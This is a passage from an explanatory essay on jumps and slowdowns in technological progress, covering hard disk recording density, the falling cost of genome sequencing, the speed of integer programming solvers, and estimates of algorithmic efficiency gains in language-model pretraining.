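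The faster progress may also have begun slightly earlier. For three decades, manufacturers had coated disks with paint containing iron oxide particles, and these disks reached about 20 million bits per square inch, according to the IEEE Magnetics Society's *The Evolution and Revolutions in Disk Drive Recording*. If they reached that density in about 1986, density rose fivefold over the next four years, including the gain from the first MR drive. Some of that increase probably came from smooth disks coated with a thin metal film.

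Improvements in the head and the disk also reinforced each other. With a separate part for reading, engineers could design the inductive part purely for writing, and it eventually produced a field about ten times as strong. A stronger field can magnetize materials that are harder to demagnetize. Those materials hold smaller bits and give the reading part a stronger signal.

Several other parts had to change as well. Grochowski and Halem list lower flying heights and a coding method called PRML, which finds the most likely sequence of bits when neighbouring pulses in the signal overlap. Without it, engineers would have had to keep the pulses further apart. By 2001, according to White in the physics newspaper *APS News*, heads flew 5 nanometres above a surface moving at 40 metres a second. At such distances small bumps on the disk can heat the sensor and swamp its signal, so IBM redesigned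 the amplifier to recover quickly. IBM also had to protect the sensor from corrosion and electrical discharges. These unexpected problems delayed the first MR head by three or four years. GMR heads came to market faster partly because they worked with the rest of the drive in much the same way as MR heads, so engineers didn't have to solve most of these problems again.

Better sensors account for only part of the gains. The change in resistance grew by a few tens of times from Kelvin's metals to modern tunnelling heads, while density grew about 9,000-fold between 1990 and 2014.

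### A better part or stronger competition

Thompson and Best attributed the faster progress after 1991 to several causes, although they had good reason to credit their employer's invention. New independent makers of heads, disks and electronics had increased competition. Small drives, which took less time to design, had taken the technical lead from large ones. IBM had also chosen to compete mainly through technology, and they suspected that without IBM the industry would have moved more slowly and competed on manufacturing cost.

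Public research money contributed too. In 1990, when disks stored about 100 million bits per square inch, a research centre funded by the US National Science Foundation aimed to demonstrate 4 billion. It succeeded within four years, according to Scientific American's *Kryder's Law*. Products took a few years longer. When Grochowski's *Emerging Trends in Data Storage on Magnetic Hard Disk Drives* surveyed the market in the late 1990s, 4 billion was the highest density on sale.

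More money and competition would probably not have been enough with the old inductive head. Growth of 60% a year for six years multiplies density by about 17. Under the scaling rule above, the inductive head would have lost about seven-eighths of its signal-to-noise ratio over that period. Engineers could have recovered some of that loss through better coding and lower flying heights, but they were already using those for other gains.

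The second acceleration, after 1997, is stronger evidence that the head mattered. Small drives and independent component makers were well established by then, yet growth rose from 60% to about 100% a year when GMR heads arrived. But the head may not explain the whole rise, because competition was probably getting tougher at the same time: most of IBM's rivals adopted MR heads only from 1996 and GMR heads in 1999. A better test would compare IBM's drives with those of rivals that still used inductive heads in the early 1990s. If the head explained the whole difference between 25% and 60% a year, IBM should have had a lead of about 3.4 times after five years.

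Other new components had less effect. IBM introduced thin-film heads, still inductive but made somewhat like computer chips, around 1979, and density kept growing at the same slow rate. Tunnelling heads arrived in 2004, when progress was already slower than in the 1990s, and didn't restore that pace. They may have prevented a worse slowdown, but a new part doesn't guarantee faster progress. The MR head seems to have mattered so much because reading was the main obstacle and the other parts still had room to improve.

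### An old design with a new part

In 1990 the hard disk was old and its progress had slowed, which are two of the three signs of a mature technology described earlier. Grochowski and Halem note that the disk's basic architecture had changed very little, and Thompson and Best thought an engineer from the RAMAC project would easily understand a description of a drive from 2000.

Hard disk density was far from its limit, although experts had thought it was close. Thompson and Best cite earlier predictions that density would stop at 2 million, 7 million and 130 million bits per square inch. In 1991 density was almost exactly at the last of these figures, and it has since risen about 16,000-fold.

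The hard disk is better described as a mature technology that sped up because one of its parts was new than as a new technology replacing an old one, like the LED. Only the reader, the MR head, was new. It depended on disks, arms, motors and codes that engineers had been refining for decades, and areal density measures what the whole drive achieves. Genome sequencing is different because a new method replaced most of the old process.

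### The slowdown and heat-assisted recording

By 2000 the main obstacle had moved from the head to the disk. Each bit covers a few hundred magnetic grains, and engineers have to shrink the grains along with the bits to keep the noise down. Halving a grain's dimensions cuts its volume to an eighth, and the energy that keeps it magnetized in one direction falls by the same factor. Below a certain size, ordinary heat can flip a grain's magnetization and erase the data, a constraint engineers call the superparamagnetic limit.

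Thompson and Best expected a limit at about 40 billion bits per square inch with simple shrinking and at 100 to 200 billion with various improvements. ESJ's *Enterprise Storage* (2000) reported that all the leading manufacturers expected yearly gains of 120% to end within three to five years, at around 150 billion. Disks reached 380 billion by 2008. The forecast of slower progress was much more accurate, since growth fell to about 39% a year from 2003.

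Perpendicular recording, an old idea, helped manufacturers get past the limit. It magnetizes the grains upright instead of flat along the disk, and researchers had tried it since the earliest years of magnetic recording. Thompson and Best judged that at the densities of 2000 it was no better than the usual method, and that a company that stopped to switch would fall fatally behind rivals that were doubling density every eighteen months. Fast progress with one method can thus delay its replacement. Manufacturers adopted perpendicular recording in the mid-2000s, when the usual method was nearing its density limit.

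After 2011, annual growth in density dropped to single figures. Physics looks like a larger cause than falling budgets. The market research firm TRENDFOCUS attributed the slowdown to shrinking sales of drives for personal computers and to manufacturers' cuts in development budgets and staff, but the timing fits this only partly. Density grew by just 6% a year between 2011 and 2014, yet the industry's revenue was about $33 billion in both years and fell only afterwards, according to figures collected by Fontana and colleagues. Revenue is, however, only a rough guide to research spending.

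Magnetic tape supports this view. Tape is older than the hard disk, but in 2017 its bits were still more than 200 times larger than a disk's. Its density grew by 21% a year from 2008 to 2016, compared with 14% for disks. Engineers could keep shrinking the bits with methods that disks had already used.

The slowdown looks milder when measured by drive capacity or price per gigabyte. Manufacturers increased the number of platters from four to seven or eight as drives grew from 4 to 10 terabytes. From 2013 to 2016, the price of a gigabyte fell by 18% a year, while density rose by only 7% a year.

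The latest attempt to speed up density growth is heat-assisted magnetic recording (HAMR). Its disks use a material that holds its magnetization so firmly, even in very small grains, that a normal write head cannot change it. A laser in the head therefore briefly heats each spot during writing. According to *Library of Congress Storage Architecture Meeting 2026* (2026), Seagate began shipping these drives in quantity in early 2025, after more than 25 years of work and 14 years after a laboratory demonstration.

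The highest density in any product rose from about 1.8 trillion to 2.13 trillion bits per square inch between 2024 and 2025, or 18%. This is more than double the average annual increase since 2011, though below the rate of the slow decades before 1990. By March 2026, Seagate had drives of up to 44 terabytes in production with two large cloud companies (Seagate, 2026). These drives use HAMR, but Western Digital planned a 40-terabyte drive without it for the second half of the year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Seagate begins shipping 44TB hard drives with HAMR tech to data centers*.

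Seagate's management said in October that the move from 4 to 5 terabytes per disk was going better than expected and that the company would stay with ten disks per drive, according to *希捷电话会* (鲍, 2026), a Chinese report on its earnings call. Its capacity gains should therefore come almost entirely from density. Tom's Hardware's *High capacity HDD roadmap* lists the company's targets as 50 terabytes per drive in 2028 and more than 80 in 2031. Reaching the 2031 target from 44 terabytes in 2026 would require growth of roughly 13% a year, about half the rate of the 1970s and 1980s.

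## Genome sequencing: a new method behind a sudden fall in cost

A DNA molecule is a chain of four kinds of chemical units called bases, and sequencing means working out their order. A human genome has about 3 billion bases. In 1977 Fred Sanger and two colleagues published the method that laboratories mainly used for the next three decades. *The effect of next-generation sequencing technology on complex trait research* (Day-Williams and Zeggini, 2011) describes those decades as 28 years of gradual progress between two bursts, one in the 1970s and one after 2005.

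Between October 2007 and October 2008, the cost of sequencing a human genome fell by a factor of 21, as large sequencing centres switched from Sanger's method to a new one.

### The cost series

The best-known cost figures come from the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), a US government agency that collected spending and output reports from the sequencing centres it funded. The table uses the figures in *Technological Change Driving Scientific Questions*, by Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand.

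| Date | Cost per human genome | Yearly factor since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| September 2001 | $95.3 million | – |
| October 2007 | $7.15 million | 1.5 |
| October 2008 | $343,000 | 21 |
| October 2011 | $7,700 | 3.5 |
| October 2015 | $1,245 | 1.6 |
| May 2022 | $525 | 1.1 |

Before January 2008 the cost of genome sequencing fell by about 35% a year, slightly faster than Moore's law. From October 2007 to May 2022 it fell by a factor of 1.9 a year on average, but most of that fall came in the first four years.

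Most of these figures are estimates of what a standard human genome would have cost, because the centres spent much of the period sequencing other things, such as chimpanzees, sea urchins and tumours. Wetterstrand and LoTempio explain in *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve* that the agency multiplied the average cost of a million bases by the amount of data a human genome would need. Machines read DNA in short random pieces and make mistakes, so they have to cover each position several times, and NHGRI assumed six times for Sanger's method. In October 2007 a million bases cost $397, so the estimate for a genome of 3,000 million bases was 3,000 × 6 × $397, or about $7.15 million.

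### One reaction for each fragment

Sanger's method makes copies of DNA that stop at different points. A laboratory mixes many identical copies of a DNA fragment with an enzyme that builds matching strands, ordinary bases and a few altered ones. A strand stops growing when the enzyme happens to add an altered base, so the process produces strands of every length. In the automated version, a dye on the altered base at the end of each strand shows which of the four kinds it is. An electric field pulls the strands through a gel, in which shorter strands move faster. A detector records the colours as the strands go past, and the order of the colours gives the order of the bases.

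The cost fell steadily because engineers could improve many separate steps. *DNA sequencing at 40* (Shendure, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2017) lists dyes that allowed one reaction instead of four, a better copying enzyme, thin tubes called capillaries that replaced hand-poured gels, and software that replaced manual editing. The genome centres also copied factory methods of automation and quality control. In 1987 an automated machine could read about 1,000 bases a day. By 2001 a machine with 96 capillaries could read about 115,000, according to *Trends in IT Innovation to Build a Next Generation Bioinformatics Solution*.

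Even at that speed, one machine would have needed about 430 years to read a human genome six times. Each fragment still needed its own bacterial colony to multiply it, its own reaction and its own run through a capillary, so the cost per base could fall only about as fast as the cost of handling each fragment. By 2004 a read of 600 to 700 bases cost about $1, and Shendure and colleagues describe further improvement as increasingly marginal.

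In NHGRI's cost series, the cost per genome with Sanger sequencing fell by 41% a year from September 2001 to October 2004, then by 27% a year until October 2007. Part of the earlier fall may come from a change in accounting, since the cost halved between October 2003 and April 2004, at about the time NHGRI stopped counting the development of new technology and software as a sequencing cost. Either way, Sanger sequencing was improving more slowly in its last years in the series, and nothing suggests that it was about to speed up.

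### Millions of fragments at once

The new method, massively parallel sequencing, fixes millions of DNA fragments to a surface and treats them all with the same chemicals. In the version that came to dominate, a machine first copies each fragment in place to form a tiny cluster of identical strands. It then washes the surface with bases that carry a coloured dye and a chemical block, which stops each growing strand after it takes up one base. A camera photographs the whole surface, and the colour of each cluster identifies the base. The machine then removes the dyes and blocks and starts the next cycle.

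After 35 cycles, the machine has read 35 bases from every cluster. Engineers can get more data from nearly the same quantity of chemicals by packing the clusters more closely, whereas a Sanger laboratory needs twice as many reactions to get twice as many reads.

The disadvantage is that the reads are short. Early reads had about 35 bases, compared with 500 or more for Sanger sequencing, and much of the genome consists of repeated passages that look alike in short pieces. Laboratories mostly solved this problem by matching the reads to the human genome that the Human Genome Project had assembled with Sanger's method. The later cost figures leave out the expense of producing that first genome, although the cheaper genomes depended on it. The cheaper genomes were also a slightly different product. Wetterstrand and LoTempio write that the $1,000 genome is really a "$1000 alignment", meaning a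 set of reads matched to an existing genome. Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand put a high-quality genome assembled from long reads at around $20,000, almost forty times the last cost in the series but far below the cost in 2007.

### What happened in January 2008

NHGRI's cost figures up to October 2007 all come from Sanger machines. The January 2008 figure comes from machines made by 454, the first company to sell the new kind of sequencer, and the figures from April 2008 onward come from two other new systems, Solexa (by then part of Illumina) and SOLiD. So the sudden fall in cost begins when the figures switch from Sanger machines to the new ones.

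A larger budget does not explain the fall in cost. NHGRI's sequencing budget was about $124 million in 2007 and $123 million in 2008, well below its peak of $199 million in 2002. The cost fell whether it is measured per genome or per million bases, but the size of the fall depends on the unit. In the year to October 2008, the cost of a million bases fell by a factor of 104, five times the factor for a genome. The factors differ because short reads are harder to place, so NHGRI assumed that the new machines had to cover each position 30 times instead of six.

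A technology can jump by improvement, when one method gets much better, or by replacement, when a new method takes over, as LEDs did from incandescent bulbs. The change of machines between October 2007 and April 2008, which cut the cost of sequencing a genome by a factor of 5.3, was mostly a jump by replacement. Improvements to the new machines cut the cost by a further factor of 175 by October 2011, but their method had been on sale for only a few years. Neither fall in cost shows that a thirty-year-old method can suddenly become much better.

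### A gradual development with a sudden date

Researchers had been working on alternatives to Sanger's method since the 1980s. In the 1990s, laboratories demonstrated several of the main techniques, including ways to grow clusters of DNA copies outside bacteria. Two Cambridge chemists founded Solexa in 1998, and 454 sold its first machine in 2005. The genome centres began reporting which machines they had that year, and NHGRI often collected data on new machines before they entered routine use. But it left the new machines out of the cost series until 2008, and it excluded the cost of testing new platforms because it classed that work as development.

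A simple example with invented numbers shows how this can make steady progress look sudden. Suppose that the old method gets cheaper by a factor of 1.4 a year, while the new one starts out nine times as expensive and gets cheaper by a factor of 3:

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old method | 100 | 71 | 51 | 36 | 26 | 19 |
| New method | 900 | 300 | 100 | 33 | 11 | 3.7 |
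| Recorded cost if users switch in year 4 | 100 | 71 | 51 | 33 | 11 | 3.7 |
| Recorded cost if users switch in year 6 | 100 | 71 | 51 | 36 | 26 | 3.7 |

If users switch as soon as the new method is cheaper, the recorded cost starts falling faster but doesn't drop suddenly. If they wait two years, the gap between the two methods' costs widens, and the recorded cost falls by a factor of 7 in the year they switch, although neither method improved by more than a factor of 3 in any year.

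We can use the same reasoning to guess when the new machines became cheaper than Sanger sequencing. In April 2008 a genome cost about 4.5 times less than it would have if Sanger costs had kept falling at their recent rate. If the new method had been improving as fast as it did from 2008 to 2011, the two would have cost the same in about autumn 2006. If it had been improving as fast as it did in mid-2008, they would have cost the same in about autumn 2007. The centres therefore seem to have switched roughly six to eighteen months after the new method became cheaper, which is not surprising because they had to rebuild whole production lines.

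### What the curve alone could show

By late 2008, the cost figures alone were enough to show that something unusual had happened. In Farmer and Lafond's model, a 21-fold fall is more than seven standard deviations better than normal for a technology that had been improving at the earlier rate. But nobody could have told from the figures whether Sanger sequencing had improved or another method had replaced it. Wetterstrand and LoTempio acknowledge that the graph obscures the change of method.

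Past costs were also a poor guide to future costs, both before and after the jump. In mid-2007, extending the trend of the previous three years would have predicted a cost of over $2 million per genome in late 2011, about 300 times the actual figure. *Sequencing the Connectome*, a 2012 paper about using sequencing to map brain connections, made the opposite mistake. It reported that costs had been falling 15-fold a year and suggested that another 100-fold drop over the next few years would not be surprising. The paper had counted the three and a half years from January 2008 to July 2011 as two and a half, and the true rate was about 7-fold a year. Over the eleven years after July 2011, the cost fell only 20-fold.

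People who followed the research had better information. In February 2004 the US National Institutes of Health, NHGRI's parent agency, invited proposals for much cheaper methods. According to The Scientist's *NIH offers $1000 genome grant*, it hoped to cut the cost 10,000-fold in ten years. The intermediate goal was a 100-fold cut in the first five years, according to *Genome Technology Development Grants for the Human Genome Project and Beyond* by Schloss, who ran the programme. The cost fell 184-fold between July 2004 and July 2009, and the full 10,000-fold cut came in 2015, about a year late. In August 2007, a few months before the sudden fall, Schloss said in NHGRI's *New Grants Bolster Efforts to Generate Faster* that several of the new approaches would probably succeed.

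These forecasts were very close, but they were a funding agency's targets rather than neutral predictions, and agencies also set ambitious targets that nobody meets. The price and output of the new machines already in laboratories would have been better evidence in 2007. An observer could have used them to predict the jump without knowing the long-term trend.

### The flat years

After 2011 the cost fell much more slowly, and between April and October 2012 it rose by 12%, as Grant reported in *Price Drop for Sequencing Slows*. Between April and July 2015 it fell from $4,211 to $1,363 when the centres began using Illumina's HiSeq X Ten system. Wetterstrand and LoTempio say that the chemistry was largely unchanged and that the gain came from running many instruments in parallel. From October 2015 to May 2022 the cost fell by about 12% a year.

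The final figures are also less reliable than the earlier ones. The centres' output in the quarter ending May 2022 was enough for about 23 human genomes at the standard coverage, compared with about 17,000 in the quarter ending February 2020.

Weak competition is the most common explanation for the slowdown. Applied Biosystems had a monopoly on sequencing machines during the Human Genome Project, but at least six companies competed over the new method. Shendure and colleagues observe that both progress and competition slowed after 2012, as several rivals stopped developing their machines and Illumina became dominant. In December 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission moved to block Illumina's $1.2 billion purchase of Pacific Biosciences, a smaller maker of long-read machines. The agency alleged that Illumina was trying to protect a monopoly (*In the Matter of Illumina, Incorporated, a corporation,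 and Pacific Biosciences*). The companies abandoned the deal a few weeks later.

A monopoly could keep NHGRI's recorded costs flat even while the technology improved. NHGRI recorded what the centres paid, which included Illumina's profits. If Illumina made its chemicals more cheaply but kept its prices the same, the recorded costs would not fall.

But costs can fall quickly even when one supplier dominates. Applied Biosystems had faced little competition for years before 2001, yet Sanger sequencing became about 35% cheaper each year from 2001 to 2007, partly because the genome centres made many of the improvements themselves. Illumina was already dominant when the cost fell threefold in 2015, so the method still had room for improvement in 2012. Labour, sample preparation and overheads may have slowed the later decline, since they make up more of the total cost once reading the DNA is cheap.

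Several new competitors entered the market around 2022. By Illumina's own figures, in *Leadership perspectives* (2025), the price of a genome fell from about $20,000 in 2010 to $1,000 in 2015 and about $200 in August 2025. Competition could explain the recent fall, but Illumina also introduced a new generation of machines during this time, and it is hard to know when it would have done so without rivals.

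## Integer programming software: old theory put to use in one release

The figures for hard disks and genome sequencing reflect changes in prices, competition and the product itself as well as better technology. Software allows a cleaner comparison, because testers can run old and new versions on the same computer and the same problems. Some of the best records of such comparisons are for integer programming, a way of calculating the best plan when some choices are all-or-nothing. Its early users in the 1960s included British Petroleum, which used it to plan refinery investments, and Britain's National Coal Board, which used it to decide which mines to close.

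### How a solver finds the best schedule

Suppose that a workshop has one machine, free for 8 hours tomorrow, and four possible jobs. It gets paid only for jobs it finishes.

| Job | Hours | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | $500 |
| B | 4 | $320 |
| C | 3 | $230 |
| D | 9 | $990 |

Four jobs give only 16 combinations to check, but 50 jobs would give more than a quadrillion. The problem would be much easier if the workshop could do part of a job for part of the profit. It would then be a linear program, which computers can solve quickly with methods such as George Dantzig's simplex algorithm of 1947. Requiring whole jobs makes it an integer program. Software called a solver handles an integer program by solving a series of linear programs, with the help of three techniques.

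Presolve simplifies the problem before the search begins. Job D needs 9 hours and can't fit, so the solver deletes it. If D stayed in, the best plan with partial jobs would be eight-ninths of D for $880, which is a poor guide to the best plan with whole jobs. Without D, the best plan with partial jobs is all of A and three-quarters of B, for $740.

Branch and bound then searches for the best plan that uses only whole jobs. No valid schedule can earn more than $740, because allowing partial jobs can only raise the profit. The solver splits the problem into two branches, one without job B and one with it. Without B, the best plan is A and C for $730, which is a valid schedule. With B, 4 hours remain, and the best plan adds four-fifths of A, for a total of $720. Nothing in this branch can beat $730, so the solver discards it. In a large problem, the solver may have to split hundreds of thousands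 of times.

A cutting plane is an extra constraint that rules out some plans with partial jobs but no valid schedules. Jobs A and B together need 9 hours, so the workshop can finish at most one of them. If a and b are the fractions of A and B that it does, the solver can add the constraint a + b ≤ 1. Even with partial jobs allowed, the best plan is now A and C for $730, so the solver doesn't need to branch.

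### A field that seemed finished

Robert Bixby, who helped found the companies behind two leading solvers, CPLEX and Gurobi, tells their history in *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* (2012). By the mid-1980s, after nearly forty years of work on the simplex algorithm, specialists generally thought that software for linear programs was fully mature. Between 1988 and 2004, this software became about 3,300 times faster on the same machine, or 66% a year, while computers became 1,600 times faster. Part of the software gain came from replacing one algorithm with another, since Bixby counted the fastest of three for each problem. One of the three grew out of a method that Narendra Karmarkar published in 1984. Another, the dual simplex algorithm, dated from 1954, but developers had used it only for a narrow purpose.

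Integer programming had stagnated in a different way. The solvers introduced in the early 1970s kept essentially the same methods until the late 1990s, and became faster only because computers and linear programming did. Meanwhile, mathematicians had published a great deal of useful theory, including work on cutting planes that dates back to a 1954 paper. In 1983 and 1987, two research teams added cutting planes and presolve to commercial solvers and solved real problems that had seemed intractable, but the companies selling solvers still didn't adopt these methods.

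### The release that gained tenfold

In late 2007 Bixby ran 12 versions of CPLEX, released between 1991 and 2007, on 1,892 problems that he had chosen from a library of real business and academic problems. He recompiled every version for one type of machine and stopped any run after 30,000 seconds, a little over eight hours. For each pair of consecutive versions, he kept the problems that at least one of them had solved and divided the old time by the new, using the time limit for a version that had failed. He then took the geometric mean of these ratios. If one problem is solved 100 times faster and another at the same speed, the geometric mean is 10, compared with an ordinary average of 50.5.

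Version 6.5, which Bixby dates to 1998, was more than 10 times as fast as version 6.0. The next-largest gain was nearly 5.5-fold, for version 3.0 in 1994, when the dual simplex algorithm matured. Version 6.0 had gained little or nothing over the version before it. The eleven gains multiply to 29,530, so the ten besides version 6.5's averaged about 2.2-fold. At the average pace of those sixteen years, a tenfold gain would have taken about three and a half years.

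The total is much less certain than the ranking. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) reports that Andrea Lodi compared the first and last of these versions directly and found a speed-up of only 68. Version 1.2 solved only 15% of the problems, and the time limit caps the measured gain on the rest. If the new version takes 300 seconds on one of them, the recorded gain cannot exceed 100, however long the old version would have needed. Multiplying the gains step by step partly avoids this problem, because each step covers only problems that were solvable by then. But it assumes that each release would have sped up the other problems just as much.

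The tenfold figure for version 6.5 comes from a single step, so this affects it less, but it also depends on the test set. On another set of 758 problems, the total gain over the four releases from version 5.0 to version 8.0 was about twelvefold, so version 6.5 probably gained less than tenfold there.

### Thirty years of unused ideas

Bixby attributes the jump to a backlog of unused research. Researchers had spent about thirty years developing ideas relevant to integer programming, but virtually none had reached commercial software. For version 6.5, the CPLEX team tried to add as many as possible. In his slides *1000X MIP Tricks* (2012), Bixby examines 78 problems that were unsolvable before this release and that version 6.5 solved in under 1,000 seconds. He credits cutting planes with a factor of 33, presolve with 7.7 and better choices of where to branch with 2.7. Three other techniques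 contributed factors of only 1.1 to 1.3.

Bixby was describing his own product, but the most important techniques had indeed been published long before. The backlog explains less well why the jump came in 1998 rather than 1988. According to Bixby, the old solvers' dominance held the field back, and their closed design made it hard for researchers to build new methods around them. CPLEX let other programs call its linear solver directly, and from about 1991 a research solver called MINTO showed that cutting planes worked on general problems. Faster linear programming probably also helped, because a solver has to re-solve the linear program after adding cuts. Some of the old ideas may therefore not have been very useful until shortly before CPLEX adopted them.

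If solvers had adopted the same ideas evenly over thirty years, a tenfold gain would have meant progress of about 8% a year. Slow research progress can look like a breakthrough when a product adopts years of it at once. gw explains OpenAI's jump in 2026 the same way.

The evidence points to a one-time jump in speed, although later progress is hard to measure. Koch and colleagues cite a test in which CPLEX became 4.7 times faster between 2002 and 2012, or about 17% a year. Bixby reports that Gurobi, a new solver that started out about as fast as CPLEX, became 16 times faster between 2009 and 2012. But that took four releases, and the largest speedup from a single release was a factor of 2.9.

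### Separating software from hardware

Koch and colleagues measured progress over the next two decades. They ran solvers from around 2001 and around 2020 on a modern desktop computer and, for each problem, compared the fastest of three old solvers with the fastest of up to five new ones. To measure the effect of hardware separately, they ran the same old software on a Pentium III and on the modern machine.

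| Type of problem | Speed-up from hardware | From software | Together | Software gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 20 | 9 | 180 | 12% |
| Integer | 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 22% |

Better algorithms thus contributed more than better hardware for integer programs, but less for linear ones. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) describes a similar test of SAT solvers, which search for values that make a logical formula true. Solvers from 2019 running on 1999 hardware solved about as many problems as solvers from the early 2000s running on 2019 hardware.

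The factor of 50 covers only the 105 integer programs, out of 339, that both generations solved within 24 hours. In one standard collection of 240 problems, 149 defeated every old solver even with a day on the modern computer. The new solvers needed an average of 104 seconds for these. Nobody knows how long the old ones would have taken, so the speed-up on these problems has no definite value. Testers often count an unsolved problem as having taken the full time limit, or some multiple of it as a penalty. Koch and colleagues show how much this choice matters for the same solvers and the same 240 problems:

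| Time counted for an unsolved problem | Speed-up with a 1-hour limit | With a 24-hour limit |
|---|---|---|
| The limit | 37 | 335 |
| 10 times the limit | 226 | 1,647 |
| 100 times the limit | 1,374 | 8,125 |

They therefore report the speed-up on problems that both generations solved and, separately, the number that only the new solvers could solve. They consider the second result more impressive. A faster computer solves easy problems sooner but adds few new ones, since only 14 problems took the old solvers between 2 and 24 hours.

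Gains also vary widely between problems. In nine examples that combine new software with new hardware, the speed-up ranged from 33 to 43,725 times. Hardware accounts for a factor of roughly 20, so software contributed a factor of less than 2 for the smallest speed-up and about 2,000 for the largest. In the most extreme example, the number of subproblems in the search fell from 28,354 to 1.

Bixby describes a trick that stops two branches from covering the same solutions. It cut the time for one problem from over 10,000 seconds to 0.01 seconds, but the median gain among the problems it affected was about 1%. That one result would double the average speed in a test of 20 problems but add less than 3% in his set of 510.

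### Whether the pace has held

Koch and colleagues observed that each new idea helps a smaller share of problems, as the low-hanging fruit argument predicts. Every release still brought significant gains, presumably because developers kept adding enough ideas to compensate.

Gurobi's own figures suggest that this has continued. Gurobi reported that version 10.0, released in November 2022, solved integer programs 13% faster than the previous version, and 24% faster for those that took more than 100 seconds. Its figures for version 12.0, two years later, were 13% and 19%. Version 13.0, released in November 2025, was about 16% faster on difficult problems, according to Gurobi's *More Speed, More Ways to Solve*. For version 14.0, released in November 2026, Gurobi's *What's New* gives a gain of 26%. These gains are close to the 22% a year of the previous two decades, and all are far smaller than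 the gain in 1998.

Gurobi also claims a 92-fold speed-up from version 1.1 to version 13.0, which would be about 33% a year. That figure counts any problem not solved within the time limit as taking ten times the limit, a practice that Koch and colleagues warn can inflate results.

Linear programming may be speeding up again. Bixby wrote in 2012 that the standard algorithms had hardly improved since 2004, and version 12.0 of Gurobi was 2% to 4% faster on linear programs overall. Version 14.0 was 22% to 24% faster with the main methods, but one release is too little to show a new trend.

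Independent tests of the leading solvers no longer exist. Hans Mittelmann, a mathematician at Arizona State University, ran the best-known tests for many years. In 2018 Gurobi advertised large leads over its rivals based on 99 of the 240 problems in a new collection, and then apologized. The owners of CPLEX and Xpress had their results removed, as Mittelmann (2019) recounts in *Benchmarking Optimization Software*, a talk he updated in 2026. Gurobi withdrew from the tests in August 2024, according to Mittelmann's *Benchmarks for Optimization Software*.

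The solvers still in Mittelmann's tests have improved less than Gurobi says its solver has. In 2023, the commercial solver COPT solved 212 of the 240 problems within two hours, and in early 2026 it solved 219. Among open-source solvers, HiGHS went from 159 to 162 and SCIP from 137 to 136. The comparison is rough, because Mittelmann changed computers and, in the later tests, shuffled the order of each problem's variables and constraints. Shuffling can remove any advantage developers gained by tuning their software to these problems.

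### How far the parallel with AI goes

AI researchers have used the solver record as a precedent for measuring their own progress. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) describes the record as the largest measured gain in algorithmic efficiency in any related field over the period. The paper also notes that the benchmark's designer headed a solver company and had a reason to show large gains, and that averaging over many problems makes progress look smoother.

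The comparison works best for solvers because the task stays the same. A solver has to find the best plan and prove that no other plan is better, so two versions that succeed differ only in how long they take. Language models also differ in the quality of their answers, and developers keep changing what they want the models to do.

Testing a solver also takes very little computing compared with training a large language model. If every run in Bixby's test had lasted the full 30,000 seconds, the experiment would have taken about 22 years on one ordinary computer, or about six weeks on 200. Solver developers can try an idea on thousands of problems before a release and remove it if it doesn't help. An AI company that wanted an equally direct comparison would have to repeat a full training run with its old methods.

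The gains varied widely between problems, which is a reason for caution about AI as well. In tests, CPLEX 8.0 was about 12 times as fast as CPLEX 5.0 on average, but 528 times as fast on problems that had taken the old version more than 27 hours. The improvements helped most on the problems that needed the most computation, as do the AI training methods that Davidson describes.

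## Language-model pretraining, 2012 to 2025: a few large advances or many small ones

Nobody repeats a frontier training run with ten-year-old methods, so researchers have estimated progress in pretraining from published results or small experiments. In most of their estimates, the compute needed to reach a given performance fell by a factor of between 2 and 20 a year. They disagree about whether this came from a steady supply of inventions or from a few whose benefits grew as training runs got larger.

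### An estimate from 231 published models

The usual starting point is *Algorithmic progress in language models*, by Anson Ho and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI. They collected published results from 2012 to 2023 on how well language models predicted two sets of Wikipedia articles and an older text collection, the Penn Treebank. About 231 models came with enough information to use. They then fitted a scaling law that treats the size of the model and the amount of training text separately:

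L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), D is the number of tokens in the training text, and training compute is roughly 6·N·D. To represent better methods, the researchers let N and D grow by a constant percentage each year even when the real quantities stayed the same. A model with one billion parameters trained two years later might then count as having two billion. They tried about 90 versions of this formula and checked how well each one predicted models left out of the fit.

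Ho and colleagues concluded that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months, which is a factor of 2.8 a year. The 90% confidence interval runs from 2 to 22 months, which corresponds to a factor of between 64 and 1.5 a year. They also checked this more directly by comparing the compute of three well-known older models with that of models that matched them. This gave halving times of 5.9, 6.9 and 14.9 months, depending on the older model.

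At the central rate, better methods improved performance between 2014 and 2023 as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have. But no two models in Ho and colleagues' data show an efficiency gain as large as 10,000-fold. Compute itself grew about a million-fold in that period, and they attribute 60% to 95% of the improvement in performance to that growth. Training runs also tended to get larger as methods improved, which makes the two effects hard to separate.

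The study provides little evidence on whether progress was steady, because its main formula assumes a constant rate. Versions of the formula in which the exponents changed over time fitted the data about as well. Ho and colleagues also tested whether progress was faster after the start of each year from 2016 to 2020. It appeared slightly faster for every year tested, but the difference was pronounced only for 2017, and they had too little data to rule out smaller changes.

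### Rebuilding the total from known inventions

If methods improved 22,000-fold, it should be possible to list the improvements, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tried to do so. Its baseline was the LSTM, the leading design before 2017, which reads text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward. The transformer, introduced in 2017, gives a model direct access to all the earlier tokens, and nearly all language models now use it.

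Researchers took a small transformer of 3.6 million parameters, replaced one modern component at a time with an older one, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

| Modern component | What it replaced | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization before each layer | Normalization after each layer | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimizer | Stochastic gradient descent | 1.67 |
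| Rotary encoding of word order | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17 |
| Newer schedules for the learning rate | Older schedules | under 1.05 |

These gains don't multiply. When Gundlach and colleagues reverted four components at once, the model became only 1.33 times less efficient, compared with the 3.55 expected from the separate results. (Another way of reading the training curves gives 2.7.) Designers choose components that work well together, so an old component reduces efficiency more in a modern model than it did in the model it came from.

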